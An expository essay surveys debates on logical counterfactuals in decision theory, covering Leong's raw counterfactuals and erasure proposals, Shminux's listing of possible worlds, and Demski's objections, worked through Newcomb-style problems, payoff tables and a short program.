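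In the comments, Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong writer, pointed out that the agent doesn't know which of its options is the actual one, so it can't tell where the prediction is guaranteed to hold. If it did know, it could choose an option where the prediction fails and prove the Oracle wrong, much as the chicken rule has an agent defy a proof about itself. Nesov proposed stipulating that the Oracle is right in every world the agent considers, even though nothing guarantees this. He thinks we already treat the agent's own choice similarly, letting it vary although the agent's algorithm permits only one. He compares this to an Oracle who announces that the world will obey the laws of physics. If the agent did something it won't actually do, its thinking would have broken those laws, yet we still want to imagine the rest of that world obeying them.

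Leong didn't reject this. He said one could admit that the problem as written doesn't require the Oracle to be right in other worlds and still choose to construct those worlds so that she is.

Even then, we have to decide what else to hold fixed. Suppose the Oracle says that you will win, you bet on the Yankees, and they win. To imagine that you bet on the Red Sox, we have to change either the result of the game, what the Oracle said, or whether she was right.

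| What changes if you bet on the Red Sox | What happens | Your payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The result of the game | The Red Sox win, as the Oracle's words now require | +2 |
| The announcement | The Oracle says that you will lose, and you do | −1 |
| The Oracle's accuracy | The Oracle says that you will win, and you lose | −1 |

The EDT agent's reasoning relies on the first alternative, and Leong prefers the second. He says that his argument counts against CDT as well as EDT, because both take the prediction to hold in every counterfactual, but this isn't quite right about CDT. Gibbard and Harper allowed a perfect predictor to be wrong in the alternative that doesn't happen, which is the third option. Leong denies that the Oracle's words would have been the same, and he acknowledges that he has shown this only for predictions that the agent hears. In the original Newcomb's problem, the agent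 hears no prediction, so a two-boxer can accept everything Leong says about the Oracle and still hold the contents of the opaque box fixed.

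## The proposal that every option is a whole consistent world, 2018–2019

One response to these problems is to keep impossible situations out of the calculation. In *Decisions are not about changing the world* (2018), the LessWrong writer Shminux suggested listing the possible worlds and seeing what the agent gets in each. For Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, he lists two. One contains a one-boxer, who gets $1,000,000, and the other contains a two-boxer, who finds the opaque box empty and gets $1,000. A two-boxer with $1,001,000 isn't on the list because a perfect predictor makes that outcome impossible.

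Shminux bases this on the view that physics leaves no room for agents that change the world merely by making a decision. In his view, when we seem to choose, we are learning which possible world is the actual one, and what kind of person we are. He compares us to passengers in a car who predict the landscape ahead so reliably that they feel as if they were driving. A commenter objected that real steering wheels steer real cars, and that people happily ask what a driverless car "decided" before it crashed. But one can list possible worlds without settling this dispute, and still hold that agents really do make decisions.

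The method gives quick answers to several of Yudkowsky and Soares's problems. In one, an agent and her twin sit in separate rooms and each must cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, and a lone defector gets $1,001,000. Both know they reason the same way. Shminux lists only the world where both cooperate and the world where both defect, because he thinks a world where they differ is no more possible than one where 1 = 2. In XOR blackmail, he finds that refusing to pay is better by $1,000 × (1 − p), where p is the chance of termites. With a 1% chance, the difference is $990, the same as the gap between the two policies in the earlier table.

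In the cosmic-ray problem, p is the chance that a ray reverses the agent's choice. An agent that attempts to take the $100 expects 100(1 − p) − 999p dollars, and one that attempts to take the $1 expects (1 − p) − 900p. Attempting to take the $100 is better whenever p is below one half. The EDT agent in the earlier discussion took the $1 because it grouped worlds by what it would end up taking, whereas Shminux groups them by what the agent attempts. Both can start from the same list of worlds and still reach different answers.

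### Raw and decision counterfactuals

Leong reached a similar position while trying to make sense of FDT. In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019), he distinguishes two ways of constructing an alternative. For a raw counterfactual, we start with a causal model of the real world and change parts of it so that the result is consistent throughout. For a decision counterfactual, we leave the past alone and change only the choice. Leong holds that only raw counterfactuals describe what could have been, since an inconsistent situation could not have occurred.

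Leong gives the example of someone who defects in the prisoner's dilemma and wonders what would have happened if she had cooperated. In the altered model, she is the kind of person who defects until the moment of choice, when she magically cooperates. Leong calls such models inconsistent, which is too strong if he means that they contain a contradiction, because a small miracle or a hardware fault could produce the same events. But her cooperation does conflict with the model's own account of how she makes decisions. A two-boxer can accept that and still think the altered model is the right alternative to consider.

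Leong keeps decision counterfactuals as useful approximations to raw ones, because constructing a different past for every option would take an enormous amount of work and in practice we lack the data. Suppose someone took the train and wonders when she would have arrived by bus. A full account would include whatever led her to take the bus, perhaps a glance at a different timetable. But the bus arrives at the same time whatever made her take it, so we can leave the cause out.

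The approximation fails if a past that fits the new choice also changes something else that affects the payoff. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who two-boxes in a consistent world must already have been a different agent when the predictor examined her. That difference changes the prediction, which determines what is in the opaque box.

### The two-boxing world

FDT asks what the world would be like if f(x) were b, where f is the agent's decision function, x is its input, and f(x) is really a. Leong agrees that, taken literally, this doesn't make sense. He treats it as an informal way of asking about a different function. For an agent that one-boxes in Newcomb's problem, his construction goes as follows:

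1. Start with a causal model containing the agent, the predictor and the boxes. The agent's function f returns "one" on the input x.
2. Find another function f′ that returns "two" on x and resembles f in suitable ways.
3. Put f′ in place of f in every process that subjunctively depends on f. Here those processes are the choice and the prediction.
4. Run the altered model and read off the payoff.

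For the program E, this is the earlier case in which the two-boxing program B replaces A in both lines, and E pays $1,000. No fact of arithmetic has changed, because f would still return "one" if run on x, but nobody in this world runs it.

The table compares the ways of filling in the two-boxing alternative when the agent actually one-boxes and gets $1,000,000.

| | Raw counterfactual | Decision counterfactual | FDT's supposition |
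|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's function | f′, which returns "two" | f, overridden at the moment of choice | f, supposed to return "two" |
| Agent's past | One that led to f′ | As it was | As it was |
| Prediction | Two-boxing | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
| Opaque box | Empty | Full | Empty |
| Payoff | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The raw counterfactual and FDT's supposition give the same payoff, but only FDT's supposition is mathematically false. Leong considers FDT closer than CDT to his ideal because FDT changes everything that depends on the decision function. He compares the chicken rule and similar devices to paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply every statement. He thinks these devices may be easier to implement than raw counterfactuals, and that raw counterfactuals could explain why the devices work.

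One-boxing comes out ahead because of step 3, which consistency doesn't require. The world in which B replaces A only in the line that makes the choice, and the agent gets $1,001,000, is also consistent. Leong excludes that world because an agent with f′ needs a past, and the predictor would have examined the agent with that past. This is a good reason if the predictor examines whichever agent is there. It is a weaker reason in the case of the twins in separate rooms, because one twin's past could differ while the other's stayed the same. To rule that out, we need the further information that the twins reason alike.

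### Why the past can differ without backward causation

Two-boxers often complain that one-boxers want their choice to affect a box that the predictor has already filled. Leong denies that his construction involves this. He compares two complete histories, and the agent's choice doesn't alter the prediction in either. In the two-boxing world, the agent's character leads the predictor to expect two-boxing and therefore leave the box empty, so every cause comes before its effect.

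Leong therefore dislikes talk of "changing" a decision. If the agent and its surroundings are fully specified, the agent was always going to make one particular decision. He suggests saying "shift counterfactuals" instead when precision matters. In his view, causal decision theorists mistakenly think they can change the decision without changing the prediction.

This answers the charge of backward causation, but the two-boxer has another objection, which Leong himself presents in *What makes counterfactuals comparable?* (2020). The two-boxer says it is unfair to compare a one-boxer whose opaque box is full with a two-boxer whose box is empty, because their situations differed from the start. A test of aspirin would be unfair for the same reason if researchers gave it to healthy people and found that they felt less pain than a group made up mostly of cancer patients.

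Leong lists several possible replies without settling on one. We could require only that the agent have the same information before choosing in both worlds, which he says would suit EDT. Requiring identical pasts would exclude almost every theory except CDT. A commenter named Vojta proposed that two scenarios are comparable if both are possible in the agent's model and fit the agent's observations. On that definition, someone who hasn't looked inside the opaque box may compare a full box with an empty one, provided her model, unlike the two-boxer's, lets the contents vary with her choice.

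The smoking lesion problem makes it harder to dismiss the two-boxer's complaint. People usually say that an EDT agent is wrong to refrain from smoking, because it compares people predisposed to cancer with people who aren't. Leong asks whether the comparison behind one-boxing fails by the same standard. His construction seems to distinguish the cases, since the lesion doesn't run f and so step 3 leaves it in place. But a raw counterfactual also needs a past that leads to f′. If the lesion gave the agent her love of smoking, the most natural history of a non-smoker is one in which she never had the lesion. In that world she is much less likely to get cancer, so refraining looks better. To avoid this, we have to give f′ some other history, which consistency doesn't require.

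### The Cooperation Game

Leong had already argued in *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game* (2018) that links between decisions have more to do with what an agent knows than with the physical world. In his game, two players each choose A or B. Each gets 10 if both choose A and nothing otherwise. Player 1 will choose A. Before choosing, Player 2 hears either that she will inevitably make the same choice as Player 1 or that Player 1 will definitely choose A.

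| What Player 2 hears | Worlds she can compare | Her payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Your choices will match | Both choose A; both choose B | 10; 0 |
| Player 1 will choose A | Both choose A; only Player 1 chooses A | 10; 0 |
| Both statements | Both choose A | 10 |

Player 2 chooses A whatever she hears, so both statements are true in every case. The physical situation is also the same, apart from what she hears. Yet if she hears that the choices will match, she imagines Player 1's choice changing with her own, and if she hears what Player 1 will choose, she treats it as fixed. If she hears both, only one world is left, and Leong says there is no decision to analyse. (He later proposed erasing information in such cases.)

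In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, he adds a variation in which each player hears a different statement. One player regards the two decisions as linked, and the other doesn't. This would be odd if the link were a physical relation between the players, but it makes sense if the link is part of each player's model of the situation.

The game illustrates Leong's view better than it supports it, because Player 2 should choose A on either model. Suppose we change one payoff so that Player 2 gets 11 for choosing B when Player 1 chooses A. She now does best by choosing B if she hears that Player 1 will choose A, but by choosing A if she hears that the choices will match. Her best choice therefore depends on the model, and the statement that the choices will match is true only in the second case.

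Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor resembles the altered game. The agent knows that the prediction will match its choice but not what the prediction is. If links depend on what the agent knows, it should let the prediction vary with its choice. A two-boxer holds the contents of the box fixed, even though she doesn't know them, because her choice doesn't cause them. She can agree that Player 2 reasons well in Leong's game and still deny that knowledge is what matters.

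### How do we list the worlds?

A commenter asked Shminux how to construct a world in which "I am the type of person who one-boxes" or "I am the type of person who two-boxes". This is easy if the environment is already a function from policies to outcomes, but real situations rarely come in that form. Shminux replied that both worlds are possible and that you learn which one you live in by watching yourself work through the problem. The commenter then asked how to get from a description of the world to the list of possible worlds, and said that a solution would be very useful for decision theory.

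The commenter guessed that Shminux meant a form of EDT, in which an agent unsure what its own code will return picks the output with the best expected result. Such an agent has trouble with very unlikely outputs, as the cosmic-ray problem shows. Shminux answered that he was not proposing a decision theory, only noting how much utility an observer has in each world. That may be enough for an observer, but someone writing a program that makes choices still has to specify how it should list the worlds.

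Some of Shminux's own lists rely on assumptions he doesn't defend. In one example, an absent-minded driver comes to two intersections, can't tell them apart, and can't remember whether he has already passed one. Exiting at the first is worth 0, exiting at the second is worth 4, and continuing past both is worth 1. Shminux lists three possible worlds, one for each outcome. But a driver who always does the same thing at intersections that look alike can only exit at the first or pass both. To have any chance of the 4, he must choose at random, and the three outcomes alone don't determine what probability he should use. If he continues with probability q at each intersection, his expected value is 4q(1 − q) + q², which is highest at q = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

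For the smoking lesion, Shminux lists eight worlds, covering every combination of smoking, lesion and cancer, and concludes that smokers do better. Smoking is worth at most $1,000, while the lesion raises the chance of a $1,000,000 loss from 1% to 99%. His conclusion therefore fails if the lesion is even about a tenth of a percentage point more common among smokers. One commenter noted that the problem depends on the lesion's probability being independent of smoking. A CDT or FDT agent gets that independence from a causal graph, the kind of tool Shminux hoped to avoid.

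The same difficulty appears in a game the first commenter proposed, in which two players each choose 0 or 1. A player who chooses 1 loses 1 point, and the other player gains 9 or 10.

| | Player 2 chooses 0 | Player 2 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses 0 | 0, 0 | 9, −1 |
| Player 1 chooses 1 | −1, 10 | 8, 9 |

The commenter worried that if both players tried to list possible worlds, each would have to simulate the other and neither would ever finish. Shminux replied that listing doesn't require simulating. There are four worlds, and we need to learn more about the players before we can give them probabilities. But those probabilities decide the matter. If the players' choices are certain to match, only two worlds remain and both players do best by choosing 1. If the choices are independent, each player gains a point by choosing 0 whatever the other does. (Shminux expected an equilibrium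 in which the players randomize, but this game has none.)

It also matters whose possibilities we list. Another commenter described a predictor who works out which of two buttons a world-listing agent will press and pays $1,000,000 for pressing the other. The world-listing agent always gets nothing, while an agent that chooses at random gets the million half the time. Shminux answered that the world with the money isn't possible for the world-listing agent. In Newcomb's problem, however, he lists a one-boxer's world and a two-boxer's world, although a given deterministic agent can be in only one of them. Leong's construction at least makes explicit whose possibilities are listed. If f′ replaces f in both the agent and the prediction, neither button pays, and the million appears only if f′ replaces f in the agent alone.

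### How similar must f′ be to f?

Leong says only that f′ should have "certain as of yet unstated similarities to f". The missing detail doesn't matter in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. The predictor responds only to the output, so any function that returns "two" gets $1,000.

The choice of f′ matters when the payoff depends on something about the agent other than its output. Leong considers a game in which the reward depends on a program's output, A or B, and on whether it runs for a short or a long time. If the program actually outputs A after a short run, "what if it had output B?" could refer to a program with a short run or one with a long run, and the rewards differ. We can require f′ to have the same running time as f, but then we have chosen which similarity between them counts.

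Requiring too much similarity leaves no alternative. Leong distinguishes external problems, in which an outside observer asks which decision maximizes utility, from reflective problems, in which an agent with full knowledge of its source code considers its own decision. The observer can freely compare one-boxing agents with two-boxing ones. Leong says a reflective agent that wants to maximize utility should consider only versions of itself that also maximize utility. But unless two options tie for best, an agent that maximizes utility can make only one choice. If one-boxing is best, no utility maximizer with the same beliefs and aims two-boxes, so no suitable f′ exists. If we drop the requirement, the two-boxing world contains an agent that reasons badly or has different aims, and it is less obvious why A should care how that agent fares.

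Vojta's comment suggests that people cope without a rule because they depart from what they know by similar amounts, and so often agree about which suppositions are reasonable. Someone who knows that May has 31 days can easily imagine it having 30, but would be indignant if asked to imagine it having 370. A program would need that shared judgement spelled out.

A commenter on *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* objected more generally that Leong had not said what to hold fixed and what to vary, which left so many free parameters that the proposal hardly reduced the problem. Leong replied that deontology and virtue ethics also have many free parameters, and that his work was at a very early stage. He argued that his opponents' view had a gap too, because a complete description of a universe and an agent provides no criterion for which impossible actions to consider. The commenter answered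 that the decision algorithm supplies the actions, since a robot has a known set of outputs, and that the hard part is to say what would follow from the outputs it won't choose.

The commenter seems right, and the point applies to raw counterfactuals too, where it is easy to name the options but hard to fill in the world around each one. Leong's proposal does have the advantage that a consistent world, once chosen, has a definite payoff, whereas a contradiction implies every payoff. Leong had claimed that a criterion for choosing the world would solve logical counterfactuals "for free". He later called this a slight exaggeration, because he would still have to explain why an agent should care about raw counterfactuals. He also said he had not spent much time looking for the criterion. He would be pleased even with a method that people could apply only by hand, since it would reveal the assumptions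 behind their intuitions.

### What if the uncertain fact is a digit of pi?

The first commenter's hardest case for Shminux was a version of the counterfactual mugging problem. A predictor who doesn't yet know the 1000th digit of pi works out whether an agent would pay her if it learned that the digit was odd. If the digit is even, she rewards an agent that would have paid. If it is odd, she asks for the money. Say the payment is $100 and the reward is $10,000. An agent that thinks odd and even equally likely expects $4,950 from a policy of paying and nothing from refusing. But by the time the predictor asks for the money, the agent knows that the digit is odd.

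Shminux found this trivial because an agent that doesn't pay lives in a world where it has more money, whatever the digit is. That is true if we list only worlds where the digit is odd. In XOR blackmail, though, he had judged policies over all the worlds, including those that the letter rules out, and had warned against leaving out the world where an agent who would pay has termites and never receives the letter. By that standard, he should also count the world where the digit is even and the agent gets the reward.

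Shminux had said that until he looks up or calculates the digit of pi, both values are possible worlds for him. That counts against the objection that the house might not have had termites, whereas pi could not have had a different digit. The commenter pointed out that Shminux's view makes the right answer depend on an agent that knows less. The agent must be unable to calculate the digit but able to analyse the rest of the problem correctly, and how to arrange that is an open question.

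They also disagreed about whether such worlds have definite contents. The commenter asked Shminux to imagine that 1 + 1 = 3. We can then infer that 2 = 3, but we can also write 2 as (1 + 1 − 1) + (1 + 1 − 1), which becomes (3 − 1) + (3 − 1), or 4. What is true in that world therefore depends on which inferences we make first. Shminux answered that possible worlds are models in an observer's mind, and that different people may make their mistakes in different places. The commenter replied that we can answer questions about a model once it is fixed, but deciding which model to use is part of the problem.

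Leong's construction doesn't help here either, because we can replace an agent with another agent but have no other pi to substitute. If we replace a program that calculates pi with one that returns a different digit, we get a world where the program's output is wrong and the digit of pi is still odd.

The remaining option is to define the possible worlds by what the agent doesn't know. Vojta was happy to reason about the sixth digit of pi being 7 because he didn't know what it was, and expected trouble only if he calculated it. A later post, *Sketch validity criterion for logical counterfactuals*, turns this into the rule that a logical counterfactual is valid for an agent if and only if it is consistent with what the agent knows and believes. A contributor to *How counterfactual are logical counterfactuals* likewise holds that such suppositions make sense only for agents whose limited resources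 keep them from working out the truth, and adds that nobody yet has a satisfactory theory of such agents. The rule suits someone who hasn't calculated the digit, but in the mugging the agent already knows that it is odd.

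## Erasing information when only one world is left, from 2019

Leong's construction compares consistent worlds, so it needs at least two of them, and some problem statements leave only one. If both boxes are transparent and the predictor is perfect, only an agent that will one-box can see the $1,000,000. In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Leong says that, taken literally, this agent should do the only thing it can do. He calls such problems trivial and thinks they are more common than people expect. An agent faces one if it already knows its choice, or if it knows that it maximizes utility and no two of its options tie for best.

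Leong gets a problem worth solving by erasing information from the problem statement until several consistent worlds fit what remains, then compares them. This revises the view he took in the Cooperation Game, where the alternatives depended on what a player actually knew. They may now depend on what she would know if she had forgotten something. He admits that this slightly changes the problem.

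### Forgetting that the box is full

With transparent boxes, erasure goes as follows:

1. Erase what the agent is going to choose.
2. Erase the fact that the box is full, because with a perfect predictor this reveals the choice.
3. List the agents that fit what is left, and work out what each of them gets.
4. Choose the act of the agent that gets the most.

A one-boxer sees the million and takes it. A two-boxer finds the large box empty and leaves with $1,000. Both worlds are consistent, and one-boxing comes out ahead. (To apply the predictor's rule to a two-boxer, Leong uses his earlier device of feeding the agent an input that represents a full box.)

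The comparison also changes whose payoff counts. The original question was about an agent looking at a million dollars, but the two-boxer in step 3 is looking at an empty box. Leong says it would be natural to widen our concern to the agent at the end of the problem, whatever it has seen. Two-boxers won't find this natural, because they were asking about the person in front of the money, and forgetting that the money is there removes the fact their argument depends on.

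Leong also says that the reward depends only on whether an agent one-boxes or two-boxes. That isn't quite right under his rule, where the predictor fills the large box if the agent would one-box on seeing it full. An agent that would take both boxes if the large one were full, but only the large one if it were empty, finds it empty, one-boxes and gets nothing. So even here, one-boxing can pay either $1,000,000 or $0.

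### When one act has several payoffs

Leong discusses this difficulty in a longer game. After one-boxing in transparent Newcomb, the agent can choose between $1,000 and $2,000, and after two-boxing it can choose between nothing and $10 million. If we erase everything about how the agent decides, four kinds of agent remain.

| First choice | Second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
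| One box | $2,000 | $1,002,000 |
| Two boxes | $0 | $1,000 |
| Two boxes | $10 million | $10,001,000 |

Neither first choice now has a definite value. We could average the possible payoffs, but the averages depend on how often agents with no known aims take the larger sum. If they take it half the time, one-boxing averages $1,001,500 and two-boxing $5,001,000. If they take it less than about a tenth of the time, one-boxing looks better, though it would be odd to pass up ten million dollars because an imaginary agent might decline it.

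The agent could count on itself to take the larger sum later if it remembered that it maximizes utility. But remembering this would again leave only one world, because a utility maximizer that knows these payoffs will certainly two-box now.

Leong therefore treats all three decisions as one. A policy specifies the first choice, what the agent would pick after one-boxing, and what it would pick after two-boxing. There are eight such policies, each with a single total, and we can safely erase the agent's aims because the policy already includes its later choices. Under the two best policies, the agent two-boxes and then takes the $10 million. They differ only in the choice between $1,000 and $2,000, which never comes up. An agent with either policy never sees the million in the box.

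Erasing information is close to updateless decision theory (UDT), and a commenter asked what erasure adds to an updateless approach. Leong answered that UDT needs as an input which choices depend on which others, and that he was trying to work out how to determine this. He expected any solution to fit into UDT.

### Forgetting one's own code

The 5-and-10 problem arose because an agent that could examine its own code proved that taking the $10 would pay nothing. Leong's agent forgets everything about itself except that it takes the $5 with some probability p and the $10 otherwise. Its expected payoff is 5p + 10(1 − p), or 10 − 5p, which is highest when p is 0. The misleading proof begins by working out what the agent's code would do if its search succeeded, so an agent that has forgotten its code cannot start the proof.

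Leong sees no drawback to this, since the agent can prefer $10 to $5 without knowing whether it maximizes utility. Erasing the information also avoids epsilon exploration, a common precaution in which an agent takes each option at random with a tiny probability so that no option is impossible. He regards the chicken rule and similar devices as tricks that let an agent act as though it had forgotten its code while still having it.

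The solution assumes that we know where the agent is. Leong says his approach starts from a causal model in which somebody has already identified the agent, and he considers it an advantage that we needn't find the agent among the atoms of the universe. This assumption causes no problem for the two-line environment in the 5-and-10 problem. But if an environment contained a disguised copy of the agent, we would have to know about the copy to erase its output too. The graph method also required whoever drew the graph to find such copies.

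### Who does the forgetting?

Whether a problem needs erasure can depend on who is considering it. In one of Leong's external problems, the agent could have any goals, so the observer can compare one-boxers with two-boxers in the original Newcomb's problem without erasing any information. In a reflective problem, the agent knows its own code and goals, so it has fewer possibilities to compare. A problem is external because the observer is outside it, though the agent can still be part of the world it reasons about, along with predictors and copies of itself.

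Leong's first thought was that erasure works wherever rewards depend only on what an agent does or what others predict it will do. Yudkowsky and Soares designed FDT for such problems. They exclude a game that rewards agents for choosing the alphabetically first option *because* it comes first, and punishes all other agents. Leong thinks some other problems are also fair, such as the game in which the reward depends on a program's output and on whether its run is short or long. A program could calculate all four rewards and then either stop at once or keep running before it answers, so it can get the highest one. The game is only roughly fair, because a program that can also handle other problems, or that checks its work, runs for longer and may miss a reward for short runs.

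He also makes the much stronger claim that if no erasure leaves several perfectly consistent worlds, there was no decision problem to begin with. The counterfactual mugging about the 1000th digit of pi is a hard case for this claim. If the agent forgets that the digit is odd, both an odd and an even digit fit what it still knows, but the world with an even digit is mathematically impossible. So either "consistent" means only consistent with what the agent remembers, or this mugging, on which people disagree sharply, isn't a decision problem at all.

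### The cook who serves only what you will eat

Abram Demski, who in 2015 had proposed an agent that counts impossible worlds in its plans, disagreed with Leong in a long exchange below the post. He first questioned Leong's claim that an agent with only one consistent action should take it, and asked what Leong made of Soares's view that decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent. He also said that forgetting had too many free parameters and that a decision algorithm supplies its own list of actions.

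Leong thought this was trivially true. After erasure, we can say either that the agent chooses the best world or that it rules out the others, and it makes no difference which we say. Before erasure, the other outcomes are already inconsistent, so he found it strange to say that the agent makes them inconsistent.

Demski replied with an example. A perfect predictor cooks your dinner and serves only dishes that she predicts you will eat. Suppose she serves you a pudding you dislike. You can infer that you are going to eat it, so eating it is the only action consistent with your situation. Demski says you should refuse it all the same, because if you are someone who would refuse, she never serves it to you. (He adds that we have to say what happens if you would refuse everything. She could serve nothing.)

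Erasure gives the same advice. If we forget what is on the plate and what you will do about it, we can compare a diner who would eat the pudding with one who would refuse it, and the one who would refuse gets better dinners. But you have to decide with the pudding in front of you. Demski said Leong seemed to treat erasure as a tool theorists use to turn meaningless problems into meaningful ones, and not as something agents themselves would ever do. He thought that was a mistake. The example supports him, since an agent that took Leong's literal answer as advice would eat the pudding, and the cook would keep serving it.

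He made the same point about transparent boxes. An agent that sees the million knows enough to infer that it will one-box, but CDT recommends two-boxing. That recommendation keeps CDT agents from ever seeing the million, so it can't be meaningless to ask what an agent would do, even when the answer contradicts what the agent knows it will do.

Demski also applied Soares's idea to the smoking lesion problem, which assumes statistics about smoking and cancer that a population of EDT agents might never produce. Some philosophers still blame EDT for the advice it would give there. Demski took Soares's idea to suggest that EDT instead deserves credit for keeping its agents out of the situation. Leong answered that this would rate an agent on whether it can be put in the situation, not on what it would do there. He thought the impossibility of a situation is sometimes a reason for or against a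 decision theory and sometimes a sign that the problem is badly stated.

Leong and Demski came closer to agreeing about inputs. Leong had argued that agents make their situations inconsistent only by analogy, and that, literally, nobody can put a certain program in the situation that a certain input represents. Demski mostly agreed but said that agents literally do make their situations inconsistent. He also doubted that "input" covers every case, because an agent's own reasoning may be what accurately predicts its action. For example, an agent with the chicken rule would take a different action if it proved that it would take a particular one, and it never finds such a proof. Both statements are literally true, and neither involves an outside input. Leong acknowledged some tension between his two posts. He proposed combining their methods, using erasure to restate the problem so that all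 we need to know about an agent is how it responds to inputs.

### Which actions count, and which facts to forget

Leong then restated his claim more cautiously. He said that a fully determined problem is trivial on the most straightforward reading, where an agent's options are the actions consistent with the problem statement. Allowing more options requires a different reading, and he saw two candidates, Demski's, which allows inconsistent actions, and his own, which erases facts. He objected that, under Demski's reading, nothing determines which inconsistent actions count as ones the agent could have taken.

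Demski's answer about the given list of outputs deals with this complaint for an agent that is choosing. If a program's outputs are "true" and "false", it considers those two, and nobody has to explain why it doesn't consider the number 2. For other agents, he said, we can examine a record of the program's run to see which actions it considered. Leong replied that some agents take shortcuts instead of going through their options one by one, and that we may also want to criticize an agent for overlooking an option. The last point seems right, and a record of what the agent considered wouldn't help with it.

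Leong and Demski had different tasks in mind, as their versions of the 5-and-10 problem show. In Leong's version, a theorist receives a complete description of a world, including the agent, and must judge whether the agent chose well. In Demski's, the theorist receives a world with a hole in it and must write an agent to fill the hole. The agent will know its own code, so from its point of view the world has no hole. It must take the $10 using reasoning that also works on other problems. Some agents are misled by false proofs, while others, such as those with the chicken rule, never encounter this problem.

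Leong summed up the difference with three ways of looking at a decision:

- a complete description of a world with an agent marked in it
- a decision problem as an outside observer sees it
- the same problem as the agent sees it

He wanted to get from the description to the observer's problem, and he thought Demski was working on the next step, from the observer's problem to the agent's. He warned that skipping the earlier step means making assumptions about it without noticing. For the time being, he would have been content with a criterion that an outside evaluator could use to judge whether a real agent had decided well.

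Demski thought that stating the problem formally should remove most of the difficulty in interpreting it. Either the formalism somehow requires us to forget things, which he found odd, or it contains impossible actions that we have to deal with. Leong replied that a formal statement already includes an interpretation, which somebody has to defend. He would have to justify the forgetting, and Demski would have to explain why anyone should care what happens in an inconsistent situation. Leong expected his task to be much easier because his worlds are at least consistent.

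For the original Newcomb's problem, he has a point. "Agents like this one leave with a million" is a fact about a possible world, whereas the payoff in a contradictory situation depends on which rules of inference we suspend. The advantage is smaller when the method requires erasing information. Someone who sees that the box is full can agree that a world where it is empty is consistent, and still ask why that world should matter to her now that she knows she isn't in it.

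By the end, Demski thought they disagreed mainly about what to study first. He still suspected that Leong's approach was "not going to be embedded enough", meaning that it relied on a view from outside the world that nobody has. The theorist is also part of the world, and her description of it may be wrong in ways that none of her hypotheses allow for. She therefore wants agents that do well even without a complete description, and a theory that starts from complete descriptions may contain assumptions that she will later have to discard. A further comment raised the practical problem that a person who has to work out by hand what to forget is using an outside view that the agent lacks. Leong had no method to offer, but he thought that even a failed search for one might be instructive.

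### Relaxing an assumption

By September 2019, Leong no longer held that all other kinds of counterfactual get their meaning from raw ones, which he now called an especially useful model. Demski wanted agents to consider inconsistent situations, and Leong tried to make sense of these by treating them as data to look things up in. For example, a record might list a mouse as alive and a cat as both alive and dead. In classical logic, the contradiction about the cat implies that the mouse is also dead. A program that looks up the mouse finds only that it is alive, and could assign the record a value on that basis. Leong could not yet say why an agent should want the record with the highest value.

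In November, Leong criticized erasure itself in *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*. Forgetting the full box had always seemed shaky to him, so he instead assumed only that either the agent or the predictor's simulation of it sees the full box. This makes little logical difference because the predictor already considers how the agent responds to a full box. The weaker assumption therefore adds nothing to the rest of the problem, and adopting it amounts to deleting the original one. Leong preferred it because people will more readily accept the result as the same problem. He concluded that we should ask which assumption to erase *or relax*, and he considered renaming the approach.

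The dispute over the commenter's Haskell program is easier to follow with a version in the style of the earlier programs:

```
def E():
    if A("full") == "one":
        seen, large = "full", 1000000
    else:
        seen, large = "empty", 0

    if A(seen) == "one":
        return large
    else:
        return large + 1000
```

If A always returns "two", E runs without contradiction and returns 1,000. The agent's code receives the input "full" only in the first call, where the predictor is finding out what it would do. The box is empty by the second call. A must therefore be a one-boxer if "you see a full box" describes the second call, but can be a two-boxer if the phrase may describe either call.

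Leong compared the Haskell program to a valid proof, which can still reach a false conclusion from a false premise, so the choice of program needs its own justification. The comparison fits because the program shows what follows from each reading of the problem but not which reading a speaker had in mind.

Some people say no justification is needed because the agent can't tell whether it is the simulated one, so "you see a full box" may be true of it in the simulation. Leong thinks this is confused. He argued that a predictor needs to reproduce only the part of a mind that makes the decision, and might foresee the choice by general reasoning without simulating anyone. He also argued that even a perfect copy isn't automatically the same thing. If he forged Michael Jackson's signature on a CD and sold it to you as real, he would have lied, even if the forgery matched a real signature atom for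 atom. Another commenter objected that there is no sharp line between a person and a simulation, since you could replace a person's neurons with machines one at a time, so decision theory can't have separate rules for the two. Leong accepted that some simulations might be you in some sense, but not that all of them are.

### Counterfactuals as a convention

Leong now said that social convention, not mathematics, determines what counts as the same problem. He compared ways of wording Newcomb's problem. "The predictor is perfect" sounds as though it holds whatever you choose. "You learn from an infallible source that the predictor will get your choice right" may describe only what actually happens. "The box in front of you contains $1 million" is similarly unclear. "The box contains either nothing or $1 million, and in this case it contains $1 million" is clearer, because it gives a rule for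 every alternative and then a fact about this one. Rules of a game usually apply to every alternative, because players try to win under the rules, not to change them.

Another argument against erasure is that it's unnecessary if the problem's wording already indicates which facts hold in every alternative. If the wording doesn't indicate this, the problem is ambiguous, and an erasure is one way of choosing a reading.

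It sounds odd that a convention could determine which decisions are good. Demski compared counterfactuals with probabilities, which many people regard as subjective though they must satisfy strict rules. One rule for counterfactuals might be that if you suppose you did what you actually did, you should get what actually happened. That rule doesn't decide between one-boxers and two-boxers, because they disagree about the act that doesn't occur. Convention can explain why people who read the same story often imagine the same alternatives, but in Newcomb's problem they don't, and a two-boxer can say that her convention is the usual one.

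### Can we explain counterfactuals without using them?

In 2021 Leong began to argue that we can understand counterfactuals only from within counterfactual reasoning. He rejects Lewis's view that other possible worlds are as real as ours, so he thinks counterfactuals must be at least partly a human construction. Perhaps they are built into how people understand the world, in which case we can describe them only by using them. Or perhaps people adopted them because they are useful. But to show that they are useful, we have to imagine what would happen if we thought in some other way, and do so for a range of circumstances, both of which are counterfactual. Leong accepts this circular reasoning because any justification has to start somewhere.

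In 2022 he offered $1,000 for the best post on the idea. tailcalled (2022) won with *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"*, which argues that counterfactuals are made up but causation is real. On this view, the universe started in an orderly state and has developed from it by causal laws, and a counterfactual is an altered version of that process that we use to ask questions about the original.

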